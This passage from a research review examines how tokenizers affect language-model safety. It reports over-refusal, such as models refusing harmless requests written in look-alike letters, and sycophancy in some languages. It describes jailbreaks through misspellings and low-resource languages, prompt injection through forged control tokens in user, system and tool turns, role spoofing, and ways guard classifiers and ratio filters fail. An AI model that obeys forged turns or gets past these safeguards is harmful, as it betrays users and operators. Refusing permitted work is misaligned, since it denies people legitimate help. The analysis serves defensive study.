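Byte-level input keeps every character but makes sequences much longer, which requires more computation. ByT5's tokenizer uses 4.4 tokens per English word, while the other 13 tokenizers use between 1.1 and 1.8. The extra computation may be worthwhile. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *Byte Language Models* that byte-level models with two added techniques consistently outperformed token-based ones as model size grew.

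It is less clear that working with bytes makes a model robust. Altıntaş and colleagues also tested two recent designs, BLT and Bolmo, which group bytes into longer units. Bolmo 1B lost 0.23 on English noise, more than any of the 14 TokSuite models. These systems learn from training data where to divide the text, so they may have learned something like a tokenizer, with similar weaknesses. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) argues more generally that byte-level input moves tokenizer design elsewhere rather than eliminating it.

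All of these figures are for accuracy. No published study appears to have compared how often byte-level and token-based models refuse harmful requests.

### Misspelled harmful requests

The most direct evidence on safety comes from Wolf and colleagues. They replaced random characters in the 200 harmful requests from their retokenization experiments, then gave the altered requests to OLMo-2-7B in their canonical tokenization. The share of unsafe answers rose from zero with no replacements to 19.5% with eight replacements per request.

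Nobody selected those replacements to weaken refusals, and any user could type similar ones, so the result is more relevant to ordinary chat products than the 40.0% the same model reached with adversarial splits. However, the true rate of harmful answers may be lower than 19.5%, because the judge was again Llama Guard, which overcounted unsafe answers in the earlier experiment.

A few ordinary typing errors seem to matter much less. *Latent Undertow* (2026) compared how Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B answered clean and misspelled versions of malicious requests. In 27 of 294 comparisons, the model refused one version and complied with the other. It refused the misspelled version in 12 of these and complied with it in 15. Most of those 15 had an error in every second word. The overall refusal rate would have moved by only about one percentage point, so an evaluator who compares only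 the averages could easily miss that the decision changed in 9% of cases.

### When a low rate of harmful answers is misleading

In some experiments, models appear to become safer when the text is altered. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, tested five open models with three to nine billion parameters on several versions of 300 harmful requests. An automated judge sorted the answers, with a separate category for misunderstood requests. The table gives percentages, and a small remainder of answers fitted no category.

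| Version of the request | Harmful answer | Safe response | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9 | 76.9 | 0.3 |
| Invisible characters | 17.2 | 82.1 | 0.7 |
| Look-alike letters | 16.9 | 76.3 | 6.3 |
| Digits and symbols in place of letters | 2.4 | 60.4 | 36.5 |

The heaviest alteration reduced harmful answers to almost nothing, mainly because the models could no longer read the requests. Of the 343 harmful answers to plain text, 242 became misunderstandings and only 67 became safe responses. In one case, Mistral 7B misread a disguised "step-by-step" as the dimensions of an image. A test that counted only harmful answers would have recorded the whole reduction as an improvement in safety.

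The averages also hide changes in the other direction. With look-alike letters, 207 of those 343 answers were still harmful, and another 46 requests drew a harmful answer only in the altered version, for a total of 253. Some of these 46 may be due to chance, since Maddula sampled one answer per request with the models' default randomness.

The small improvements for invisible characters and look-alike letters are hard to interpret for other reasons. The altered versions also contained emojis or an added question, so the characters weren't the only change. Mistral 7B produced 85% of all the harmful answers, so the averages reflect that poorly protected model more than the other four.

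Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, gave four open models 100 harmful requests and, as a control that such tests usually lack, 100 harmless ones on matching topics. They presented each request in plain text and in look-alike letters. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, look-alike | Harmless, look-alike |
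|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

When requests were written in look-alike letters, Llama refused harmless ones as often as harmful ones, so its refusals did not depend on what the user asked for. Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the two refusal rates the harm gap, and for Llama it fell from 82 percentage points in plain text to zero. Evaluators who tested only harmful requests in look-alike letters would miss this and conclude that all four models were very safe and that Llama was the safest.

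Part of the effect came from the wording around the requests. The look-alike text was inside a template that told the model it was reading an encoded message, as is common in such tests. When Zhang and colleagues put plain text in the same template, they found that the template was the main cause of the loss in two of the four models, and the characters were the main cause in a third.

They also tried one kind of styled letter, which three of the models could read without difficulty. Refusals of harmful requests did fall, from 95% to 44% for Tülu and from 92% to 59% for Llama, but Qwen's fell only to 86%. A model that doesn't refuse won't always give a harmful answer, and the template may again have contributed to the drop. The result is especially relevant to tokenizers because NFKC converts these letters to plain ones. A model whose tokenizer applied NFKC would have received the same tokens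 for the styled request as for an ordinary one in the same template.

### Is the tokenizer to blame, or the training?

A model may fail to refuse an altered request because the tokenizer fragments the text, or because safety training included too few altered requests for the model to learn to refuse them. One can separate these explanations by comparing models that share a tokenizer but differ in training.

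Tülu and Llama are such a pair. Both start from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 weights and split text the same way, but differ in the training that made them assistants. Tülu refused 48% of the harmless requests written in look-alike letters and Llama refused 99%, a difference that the tokenizer can't explain.

More safety training of the usual kind doesn't necessarily make a model handle altered text as well as plain text. Zhang and colleagues tested a model at each stage of one published training recipe. The harm gap rose from 20 to 46 points for look-alike text and from 55 to 80 for plain text, so the difference between the two barely changed, from 35 points to 34.

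The consistency training described in the previous section worked much better. With eight replacements, it reduced the unsafe rate in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues from 19.5% to at most 1.0%. The tokenizer was the same, and the training contained no misspellings, only unusual splits of correctly spelled requests. This suggests that misspelled requests are hard to refuse largely because of fragmentation, and that a model can learn to refuse them anyway. As with unusual splits, the training had to include harmful requests. A model trained only on harmless ones gave unsafe answers 26.5% of the time, which is worse than with no extra training.

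The trained models refused misspelled harmless instructions no more often than the original model did, so the improvement didn't come from refusing everything. However, refusals of misspelled safe requests that resemble harmful ones rose by 6.4 points. The models also didn't seem to have become better at interpreting misspelled text, since misspellings changed their answers to harmless instructions as much as before.

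Gaps in safety training explain the effects of misspellings better than the tokenizer does, at least in the small open models that researchers have tested. The tokenizer probably matters more for styled and invisible characters, because it can remove them before the text reaches the model.

There is little evidence on the largest commercial models. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typing errors and spacing changes reduced the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as that of open models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the same kind of weakness in GPT-5.4, even when the model reasoned before answering. Both studies measured accuracy. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) showed that models from both companies can follow instructions written in invisible characters. No published study appears to report how often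 the current leading models refuse misspelled harmful requests.

When a developer replaces a tokenizer, a change in normalization could affect safety more directly than a change in vocabulary size, because styled letters that the old tokenizer converted to plain ones might now reach the model unchanged. Outsiders can look for such a change even in a closed model if the developer offers a token-counting service. They can submit the same sentence in plain and in full-width letters, and the two counts should match if the tokenizer normalizes them.

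## Does tokenization explain why safety is weaker in some languages?

Chat models refuse harmful requests less often in some languages than in English. The gap is widest in low-resource languages, which have little text on the web for models to learn from. Tokenizers also tend to split text in these languages into more, smaller pieces. This splitting might contribute to the gap, or both might result from the lack of data.

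### How large the gap is

According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English requests into low-resource languages in 2023, and the share that got past GPT-4's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. Deng and colleagues found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to produce harmful content, even when users weren't trying to bypass safeguards.

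Simply translating a harmful request seems to work much less well as a jailbreak on newer models. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), an open-weight model gave no unsafe replies to 75 requests in English and 35 unsafe replies (9.3%) to 375 requests in five other languages. Bad translation can hide part of the gap, though. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), isiXhosa and isiZulu requests translated by people got harmful replies more often than those translated by software.

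The gap also depends heavily on which languages are tested. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) scored 14 models from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal) on harmful requests in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00, but only because the providers' filters blocked every request before it reached the model. The other twelve scored an average of 0.03 lower across all four languages than in English. Since a quarter of the requests were in English, they scored about 0.04 lower in the other three languages than in English.

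Those three languages all have plenty of text on the web. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open models in 23 languages in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They counted a language as high-resource if it made up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and as low-resource if it made up less than 0.1%. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

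| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 28.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 32.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 70.3 |

Commercial models have the same weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35% to 55% in four West African languages, according to *LSR* (2026). That test had just 14 prompts per language, so a single answer moves the rate by seven points.

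Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) ran a larger test in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help with it. On average, the models opened the page 46.9% of the time in English and 67.4% in six other languages. The four commercial models opened pages for harmless requests about 95% of the time in both English and Igbo, but their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, so the increase doesn't just reflect a greater readiness to open pages.

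Those four models are older than the current generation. There appear to be no published figures for the newest commercial models in low-resource languages.

### How a tokenizer could contribute

According to *BHARATI* (2026), Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in another language as in English. Newer vocabularies have narrowed some of these gaps, as OpenAI's GPT-4o announcement showed with a greeting in Gujarati. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes extending an existing vocabulary, which cut the average across eight Indian languages from 3.55 tokens per word to 2.18. But *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), which presents its own tokenizer, reports that a large gap for Indian scripts has persisted across generations of tokenizers.

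A larger vocabulary doesn't necessarily narrow the gap in token counts between languages. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) tested a method of building vocabularies designed to treat languages more equally. As the vocabulary grew from 45,000 to 135,000 entries, the gap between English and several Southeast Asian languages widened by 36%, because English gained more from the new entries.

A new tokenizer can also close the gap in token counts between English and another language without using fewer tokens for the other language. In Willison's counts, a Mandarin text took 1.42 times as many tokens as its English version with Anthropic's old tokenizer. With the new one, the two versions took about the same number, but only because the English count rose.

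A high token count could plausibly weaken safety in three ways. One is that a word split into many short pieces is harder to recognise, because each piece also occurs in many unrelated words. If safety training mostly taught the model to refuse requests made of familiar whole-word tokens, it might not refuse requests whose words are split into pieces.

Safety may also be weaker in some languages because their tokens are poorly trained. A vocabulary can contain whole Tamil words, but if the training data contains little Tamil, the vectors for those words stay close to their starting values, as with glitch tokens.

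Finally, a fixed token limit holds less text in languages that need more tokens per word. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports that its vocabulary used 4.97 tokens per Malayalam word before it was extended. If an evaluator caps replies at 200 tokens, a Malayalam reply would end after about 40 words, while an English one at 1.3 tokens per word could run to about 150. The judge might then miss harmful detail that would have come later in the Malayalam reply, making the model look safer than it is.

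### Which languages depend most on the tokenizer

The largest controlled experiment on tokenizers and languages is by Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*. They trained 123 models using 54 tokenizers. In the main comparison, the models had the same architecture, mix of training text in 31 languages and number of training tokens. The main outcome was bits per byte, which is a model's total prediction loss on a text, in bits, divided by the text's length in bytes. Lower values mean better prediction.

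Changing the tokenizer affected every language, including English, by more than the variation between repeat training runs. No tokenizer was best for every language, and 16 of the 54 were best for at least one.

Languages with less training text tended to be more sensitive to the choice of tokenizer. Meister and colleagues compared the spread of each language's scores across the 54 tokenizers with its share of the training text. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, was −0.52. This is a moderate correlation with clear exceptions, such as Chinese, which had the sixth-largest share of the text but the largest spread. They couldn't fully separate the effect of the amount of text from that of the writing system.

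When Meister and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of giving low-resource languages more weight in the text used to build the vocabulary, prediction in those languages got worse. Tamil received the largest share, and its loss rose the most, by 0.267 bits per byte. The rise was about half as large when training repeated no text. Meister and colleagues suspect that the models saw too little text in these languages to train the vectors of the added tokens, which is the second route described above.

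These results measure how well the models predict text. A model that predicts Tamil poorly may also understand Tamil requests poorly, but the results don't show whether it would refuse fewer harmful ones. The models had about 1.3 billion parameters and no safety training, so refusal tests on them couldn't have shown this either.

### Unusual splits outside English

Ghosh and Jyothi's retokenization experiments, on ordinary tasks in 27 languages, give some support to the idea that fragments are the problem. Languages that a tokenizer already splits finely lost more performance when the text was split unusually, and English was among the most stable. Most of the loss remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only splits within 5% of the usual length, so longer inputs don't fully explain it.

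The main results leave out nine other languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, because Qwen3's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters, with hardly any room for an alternative split. The experiment therefore provides the least evidence about some of the languages where fragmentation is worst.

Ghosh and Jyothi also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English questions split into tokens in many different ways, and report that this made it more robust in other languages. Average accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.8% on normal splits and from 71.8% to 74.8% on random ones, but the relative drop between the two stayed at about 8.6%. This suggests that the model got better at the task without becoming less sensitive to how the text was split.

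Ghosh and Jyothi say that they can't separate the effect of the vocabulary from that of the training data.

### Other explanations

The simplest rival explanation is that models get little safety training in these languages. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that most safety methods were designed for English and need large labelled datasets that don't exist for most languages.

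Models are also trained on little ordinary text in these languages, so they may not understand the request. Nawal and colleagues tested this by asking each model for a one-sentence English summary of every harmful request. The four smallest models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, recovered the point of only 10.0% of the Igbo requests. But poor understanding can't be the whole explanation, because the four commercial models understood 91.8% of the requests in Haitian Creole and still opened far more harmful pages in that language than in English.

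Aziz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the internal activity of their three models. Using high-resource languages, they found a direction in each model's activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. It also separated them well in most low-resource languages, even where the model seldom refused. However, harmful requests scored lower on it in those languages. Adding more of the direction often restored the refusal, which indicates that the harm signal was usually present but too weak to trigger one.

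This counts against the idea that fragmented text leaves a model unable to recognize what a request is about, but tokenization may still contribute to the problem. When Wolf and colleagues retokenized English requests, the refusal signal also weakened, and adding it back also restored refusals. Fragmentation can evidently weaken the signal, but a lack of safety training might do the same.

A third possible explanation is weak guard classifiers, the separate models that label text as safe or unsafe. Newer classifiers cover many more languages (17 for PolyGuard and 119 for Qwen3Guard), but the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that much of their multilingual training data is machine-translated English. It also reports that, for most low-resource languages, translating text into a high-resource language and then classifying it works better than using a multilingual classifier.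 Guard classifiers may account for part of the gap in commercial products, but not for the gap that Aziz and colleagues measured, which is in the models' own refusals.

### Has any study separated the causes?

Languages with little training text usually also have high fertility (more tokens per word), so a correlation between token counts and bad results doesn't show that tokenization is the cause. *The Token Tax* (2025) found that accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 of its comparisons, though the link was statistically significant in only 24. The paper warns that the amount of training data probably explains part of the link.

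In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that tokenization weakens safety in some languages. They tested how often six models preferred a reply that agrees with the user's dubious opinion to one that doesn't. Mistral 7B preferred the agreeable reply 28.0% of the time in high-resource languages and 57.2% in five languages that are nearly absent from instruction training, such as Khmer and Lao. Shah and colleagues attribute the increase to fertility. Their "causal evidence" is that Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, whose tokenizers handle Indian scripts well, showed almost no increase in Indian languages.

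That isn't causal evidence, because Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 reportedly also had specialised training for those languages. Some of the apparent sycophancy may also be confusion. A model that couldn't tell the two replies apart would prefer the agreeable one about half the time, and four of the six models preferred it between 45% and 57% of the time in the five least-covered languages. In the worst cases, however, the rate was above 70%.

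*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) comes closer to separating the explanations. In each of 31 languages, it measured the difference between Qwen3-32B's average internal state when the model answers as itself and when it plays a role, then compared its direction with the English one. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

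They then predicted this similarity from the language's share of web pages and its number of tokens per character. Both mattered, with coefficients of similar size (0.485 and −0.429). Only the share of web pages mattered for the size of the difference, as opposed to its direction. So tokenization may have an effect of its own, but the evidence comes from one model and an internal measure, not from refusals. Yoo and colleagues also point out that averaging over many small fragments could itself lower the similarity.

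Nawal and colleagues' data can be used to compare two models that probably have the same tokenizer, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both came out before Anthropic changed its tokenizer. The table shows how often each opened the harmful page, in per cent.

| Language | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 49.2 | 21.3 |
| Chinese | 44.1 | 23.6 |
| Hindi | 44.1 | 24.7 |
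| Lao | 57.8 | 57.1 |
| Haitian Creole | 65.6 | 73.6 |

Haiku 4.5 was much safer than the other model in English, Chinese and Hindi, but no safer in Lao and less safe in Haitian Creole. If the two models share a tokenizer, the difference must come from training that improved safety in some languages but not others. The tokenizer could still have made it harder for those improvements to carry over to Lao.

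In another of their experiments, they kept the language the same but rewrote the Chinese and Hindi requests in the Latin alphabet. The four commercial models then opened the harmful page much more often, rising from 43.9% to 74.4% of the time for Chinese and from 43.4% to 69.7% for Hindi. The script clearly matters, but a request in Latin letters has different tokens and is also less likely to resemble anything in the safety training, so this doesn't separate the two explanations either. The number of bytes per character, a rough measure of how finely a tokenizer splits a script, also didn't predict how often the models opened the pages.

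A cleaner experiment would vary the tokenizer and the safety training independently. Researchers could take two models that differ only in how finely their tokenizers split Tamil, then safety-train one copy of each with Tamil examples and one without. If tokenization explains the weaker safety, the model with the coarser splits should refuse more harmful Tamil requests after the same training. Meister and colleagues have released models that could be a starting point.

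A language written in two alphabets makes it easier to test whether token counts affect refusals. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) compared the same sentences in Latin and Cyrillic letters and found that Gemma's tokenizer produced nearly equal token counts for both. If refusals differed between two such versions, the number of tokens could not be the reason. The study examined how models represent concepts and did not test refusals.

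No study found so far has measured how much of the gap in refusals between languages is due to the tokenizer. The closest is the vocabulary-expansion study by Yamaguchi and colleagues, which controlled for the extra training but measured hate-speech scores rather than refusals. Current evidence better supports uneven training as the explanation, though tokenization is a plausible contributor.

### What an English-only re-test would miss

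Developers sometimes test only in English. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* describes an abridged evaluation of Claude Opus 4.1 in which the single-turn safety tests, with one request and one reply each, were all in English. Testing only in English saves effort on a small update, but it would be riskier after a change of tokenizer.

Changing the tokenizer can greatly affect a model's performance in other languages while leaving its English performance the same. Meister and colleagues compared a tokenizer built from six high-resource languages with one built from all 31 languages. The broader tokenizer improved prediction in 30 of them, but the change for English was smaller than the variation between repeat runs, so testing only in English would not have revealed a difference between the two models.

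Some tokenizer faults can't appear in English or other text in the Latin alphabet. Many South and Southeast Asian scripts write vowels as signs attached to consonants. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes pre-tokenization rules that break words apart because they don't treat these signs as letters. Developers tend to mistake this fault for a shortage of data, but collecting more text doesn't fix it.

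Anthropic's new tokenizer affected English far more than Chinese, so an English test might reveal a problem that Chinese users don't have. Results in one language don't reliably predict results in others, and an average over many languages can hide changes in opposite directions.

Testing in more languages has the same problem as testing with altered characters, because a model that can't cope with the input also gives few harmful answers. Nawal and colleagues checked a sample of the harmless answers that the four small models gave when told to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Of these, 40.0% were real refusals and 51.5% were excuses about the language or unusable text. A new vocabulary that helps a model read and write Hindi could therefore raise the rate of harmful answers, even if the model refuses just as often.

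## Which safeguards around a model depend on its tokenizer?

A deployed chat model usually runs inside a larger system. Serving software arranges the conversation in a template, filters screen what users send, and guard classifiers check requests and replies. A new tokenizer doesn't directly affect the parts that work only on text. But it can break those that rely on token IDs, token counts or the spelling of control tokens, even if the new model is as safe as the old one.

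### Text that imitates a control token

Only the serving software should be able to produce control tokens. If the tokenizer encodes ordinary text as a control token, a user can forge a conversation turn, and so can the author of a web page or email that the model reads.

*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) audited 256 chat tokenizers from widely downloaded open models. By default, all of them converted at least one control string typed as text into the corresponding reserved token. Tokenizer software has an option meant to prevent this, but 56.6% of the tokenizers still did so with the option on. The option covers only tokens that the developer has declared special, and many developers haven't declared the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap for tool markers in 33 of 67 distinct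 tokenizer configurations.

With the option on, users could forge control tokens in 85% of the Qwen tokenizers in the audit, but in none of those from Meta, Google or OpenAI. A new tokenizer can therefore introduce or remove this vulnerability, depending on how the developer declares its tokens. Developers can check for it by encoding each control string as a user's message and confirming that the result contains no reserved token IDs.

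Some systems delete control strings from untrusted text. If a new version has new control strings, an outdated filter will keep deleting the old ones and let the new ones through without raising an error.

A chat template can go out of date in the same way. If the serving software still writes the old markers, the new tokenizer may encode them as ordinary text, leaving the conversation without real turn boundaries. The model might still give sensible answers, so the error could go unnoticed. But small template errors distorted a safety result in Wolf and colleagues' early experiments.

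### Nameless tokenization

Yang and colleagues propose a defence called nameless tokenization, which removes the link between a control token and its spelling. A tokenizer normally looks for control strings in a separate table before it applies its merges. Nameless tokenization processes message content with a copy of the tokenizer in which this table is empty, so no text in a message can produce a control token. The software that fills in the template then inserts the control tokens' ID numbers directly.

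Nameless tokenization works for any text and needs no list of dangerous strings. It left the tokens of attack-free prompts unchanged in all five tokenizer families that Yang and colleagues tested, and accuracy on ordinary tasks fell only from 89.1% to 88.9%. Filters that delete or replace control strings do more damage to legitimate text that contains those strings, such as a server log. On questions about such text, models scored 59.9% with nameless tokenization, 8.5% with standard tokenization, and between 2.2% and 24.1% with the filters.

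To test the defence, Yang and colleagues added an instruction to the text that a model was supposed to process. The instruction told the model to output a fixed, harmless string, and they counted the attack as successful if the string appeared. They varied only the markers around the instruction. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

| What introduced the instruction | Standard tokenization | Nameless tokenization |
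|---|---|---|
| No delimiter | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Forged user turn | 99.9 | 92.8 |
| Forged system turn | 46.9 | 68.0 |
| Forged tool result | 33.1 | 7.4 |

For forged user turns, the appearance of a boundary raised the success rate by 30.4 percentage points, from 62.4% to 92.8%, while the genuine tokens added only 7.1 points.

The defence worked much better against forged tool results, but only two of the five models had a tool role in their templates. Almost the whole drop in attack success came from Qwen3.8 27B, where the rate fell from 66.2% to 14.5%. The other model rarely followed forged tool results even without the defence.

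Under nameless tokenization, the success rate of forged system turns against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 25.7% to 90.9%. The defence keeps the text of the forged marker in the user's message, where the model may treat the forged instruction as part of the request. So although nameless tokenization guarantees which tokens the model receives, it doesn't guarantee that the model will behave more safely.

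The genuine tokens mattered more when the system message also told the model to treat the user's message as data. That sentence cut the success rate of the instruction without a delimiter to 4.1% on Llama 3.1 8B and to zero on Ministral 3 8B, but forged user turns still succeeded 98.3% and 99.0% of the time. Nameless tokenization lowered those rates to 50.0% and 23.3%. On these two models, the control tokens had evidently overridden the system message's instruction, which otherwise worked. Neither that instruction nor nameless tokenization helped on gpt-oss-20b, where nearly every attack succeeded.

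### How much authority a control token carries

Zhan and colleagues found a much larger effect in tool results. They inserted the same forged markers into the tool results that four open models read, and encoded them either as control tokens or as ordinary ones. Ordinary encoding makes the prompt longer, so they lengthened the other version by splitting some unrelated words. An attack succeeded if the model called the attacker's chosen tool. These are the percentages for harmful actions:

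| Model | Markers as control tokens | Markers as ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.8 | 39.7 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1 | 11.1 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 84.8 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.4 | 75.3 |

In three of the four models, correct encoding prevented most attacks. Qwen3 8B was the exception, apparently because it could use reasoning to infer the forged turn from its text. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed the reasoning, the gap widened from 8 points to 50.

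Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, but their results differed. In Yang and colleagues' basic test, encoding the markers of a forged user turn as ordinary text made almost no difference, while in Zhan and colleagues' study, ordinary encoding lowered the success rate by 58 points. This is probably because Yang and colleagues put the forged text in the user's message, which a model normally obeys anyway, while Zhan and colleagues put it in a tool result. A control token probably matters most when the model would otherwise have a reason to ignore the text.

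A control token's authority comes from its learned vector. When Zhan and colleagues replaced only that vector in Llama 3.1 with the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell out the marker, the success rate fell from 98.2% to 58.4%. It was still 96.1% when they used another control token's vector instead. Instruction tuning strengthened the preference for genuine control tokens in all three pairs of base and tuned models they compared. A model version with new control tokens has to learn their authority again, so an old measurement may not hold for it.

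Correct encoding isn't a complete defence either. Attackers who searched for substitutes made of ordinary tokens came within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of their success rate without the defence.

### Models also judge roles by style

A model can be wrong about who wrote a piece of text even if no one can forge a control token. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models assign roles largely by how text sounds, and calls the resulting errors role confusion.

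Researchers trained probes on identical web text placed inside different role markers, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied the probes to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b that included some of the model's own reasoning. The style of the text affected the results more than its label did. With the correct markers, the probe assigned an average probability of 85% to the reasoning being the model's own. The average was 83% without any markers and 85% when markers labelled the whole conversation as the user's.

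Style also affected behaviour. Ye and colleagues found that text imitating a model's reasoning and arguing for answering a harmful request succeeded 61% of the time. When the same argument was rewritten in a different style, the success rate fell to 10%.

More recent models have the same weakness. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, put imitation user turns, written as ordinary text, into tool results. They compared how often a model carried out a malicious task when an imitation turn requested it and when the real user did. GPT-5.4 followed the imitation 96% as often as it followed the real user. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed it about two thirds as often as they followed the real user, and Claude Opus 5 followed it slightly more often. The test was permissive because the tools didn't filter or escape any characters.

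According to Anthropic, Claude models from 4.7 onwards share a tokenizer, so the difference among these three Claude models probably comes from their training. Edelman and colleagues also found that training a model to resist text that imitates a user's style leaves it vulnerable to text that imitates the turn structure. A developer who fixes how a new tokenizer encodes control tokens therefore still has to test whether the model confuses roles.

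### Guard classifiers with a different tokenizer

A guard classifier usually has its own tokenizer. If the guard receives plain text, replacing the main model's tokenizer won't change its verdict on a given request. But the new tokenizer may let the main model interpret text that the guard can't. For example, it might convert full-width letters to ordinary ones, so that the main model can read a request that still reaches the guard as unfamiliar bytes.

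Different tokenizers might also be an advantage, if they make text altered to fool one classifier less likely to fool another. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, converted 100 random token sequences from the vocabulary of DeBERTa, a small language model often used for classification, into Llama Guard's tokens. Each DeBERTa token became 1.73 Llama Guard tokens on average. In a separate test, none of 50 harmful prompts altered to fool a DeBERTa classifier also fooled Llama Guard. Leong suggests that the difference in tokenization might be the reason, but did not test this.

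Another of Leong's results counts against that explanation. A second classifier built on the same DeBERTa model, and so presumably with the same tokenizer, flagged 46 of 49 prompts that had fooled the first. Llama Guard flagged only 37. If a different tokenizer provided the protection, Llama Guard should have flagged more than the second DeBERTa classifier, although the classifiers also differ in other ways.

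Streaming guards depend more directly on the main model's tokenizer because they judge a reply while the model is still generating it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that receives each token as soon as the model produces it. If the main model switched to another vocabulary, the system would have to convert the model's tokens back into text and retokenize that text for the guard.

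Retokenizing the output for the guard in the middle of a word causes a further problem. Suppose the main model uses the second toy tokenizer and writes "safest" as "s", "a", "f" and "est", while the guard uses the first. After three tokens the text is "saf", which the guard's tokenizer splits into "sa" and "f". After the fourth, the split becomes "safe", "s" and "t", so the guard has already judged two tokens that no longer exist. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a streaming guard with labels at token positions. To use the same labels with other tokenizers, the paper attaches them to spans of decoded text instead.

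A token limit can also disable a guard. Some systems use a reasoning model as the guard and allow it only a few output tokens because it only has to return a score, but its hidden reasoning counts towards the limit. According to Leong, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each when limited to 16 tokens. Software that replaces an empty reply with a default score would hide the failure.

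With o3, half the scores were valid at a limit of 46 tokens for harmless prompts and 117 tokens for altered harmful ones. If a new version of the guard needed 30% more tokens for the same reasoning, the 117 would rise to about 152. A limit of 130 tokens, which used to give valid scores for most of the altered harmful prompts, would then fail for most of them.

### Filters that count characters per token

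Tokenizers split unusual text, such as a message in cipher, into many short pieces. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses this to detect encoded prompts. Its filter divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and flags the prompt if the result is below a threshold. The filter needs almost no extra computation because the system has to tokenize the prompt anyway.

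With each of four tokenizers, the filter correctly classified more than 99% of about 120,000 original and encoded versions of English prompts. But each tokenizer needed its own threshold, from 2.69 characters per token for Qwen 3 to 2.92 for GPT-4o.

One of their examples is a 613-character passage. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits it into 128 tokens (4.8 characters per token) and an enciphered version into 294 tokens (2.1 characters per token). With a threshold of 2.92, the filter passes the original and flags the enciphered version.

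Suppose the developer keeps that threshold but adopts a tokenizer that uses 40% more tokens for English, close to the increase Willison measured for Claude's. The original passage now takes about 179 tokens, or 3.4 characters per token, and still passes. But an ordinary technical request of 600 characters goes from 150 tokens to 210. Its ratio falls from 4.0 characters per token to 2.86, just below the threshold, so the filter flags it. The same happens to any English prompt that used to have between 2.92 and about 4.1 characters per token.

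A tokenizer that produces fewer tokens could cause the opposite error, letting enciphered text through the filter. The cipher text would pass if its token count fell by 29%, from 294 to 209. A 15% reduction, like the one from Llama 2 to Llama 3, would leave it at 2.5 characters per token, still below the threshold. A larger vocabulary probably reduces the token count of enciphered text less than that of ordinary English, so this error seems less likely than the false alarms.

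The developer can calculate a new threshold from a sample of ordinary and encoded prompts, or keep the old tokenizer just for the filter, which takes a little extra computation but leaves the threshold valid. Zychlinski and Kainan already run GPT-2's tokenizer as a second check because the ratio works poorly for languages such as Chinese and Arabic, and that check wouldn't change with the main model.

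### Detectors that store token numbers

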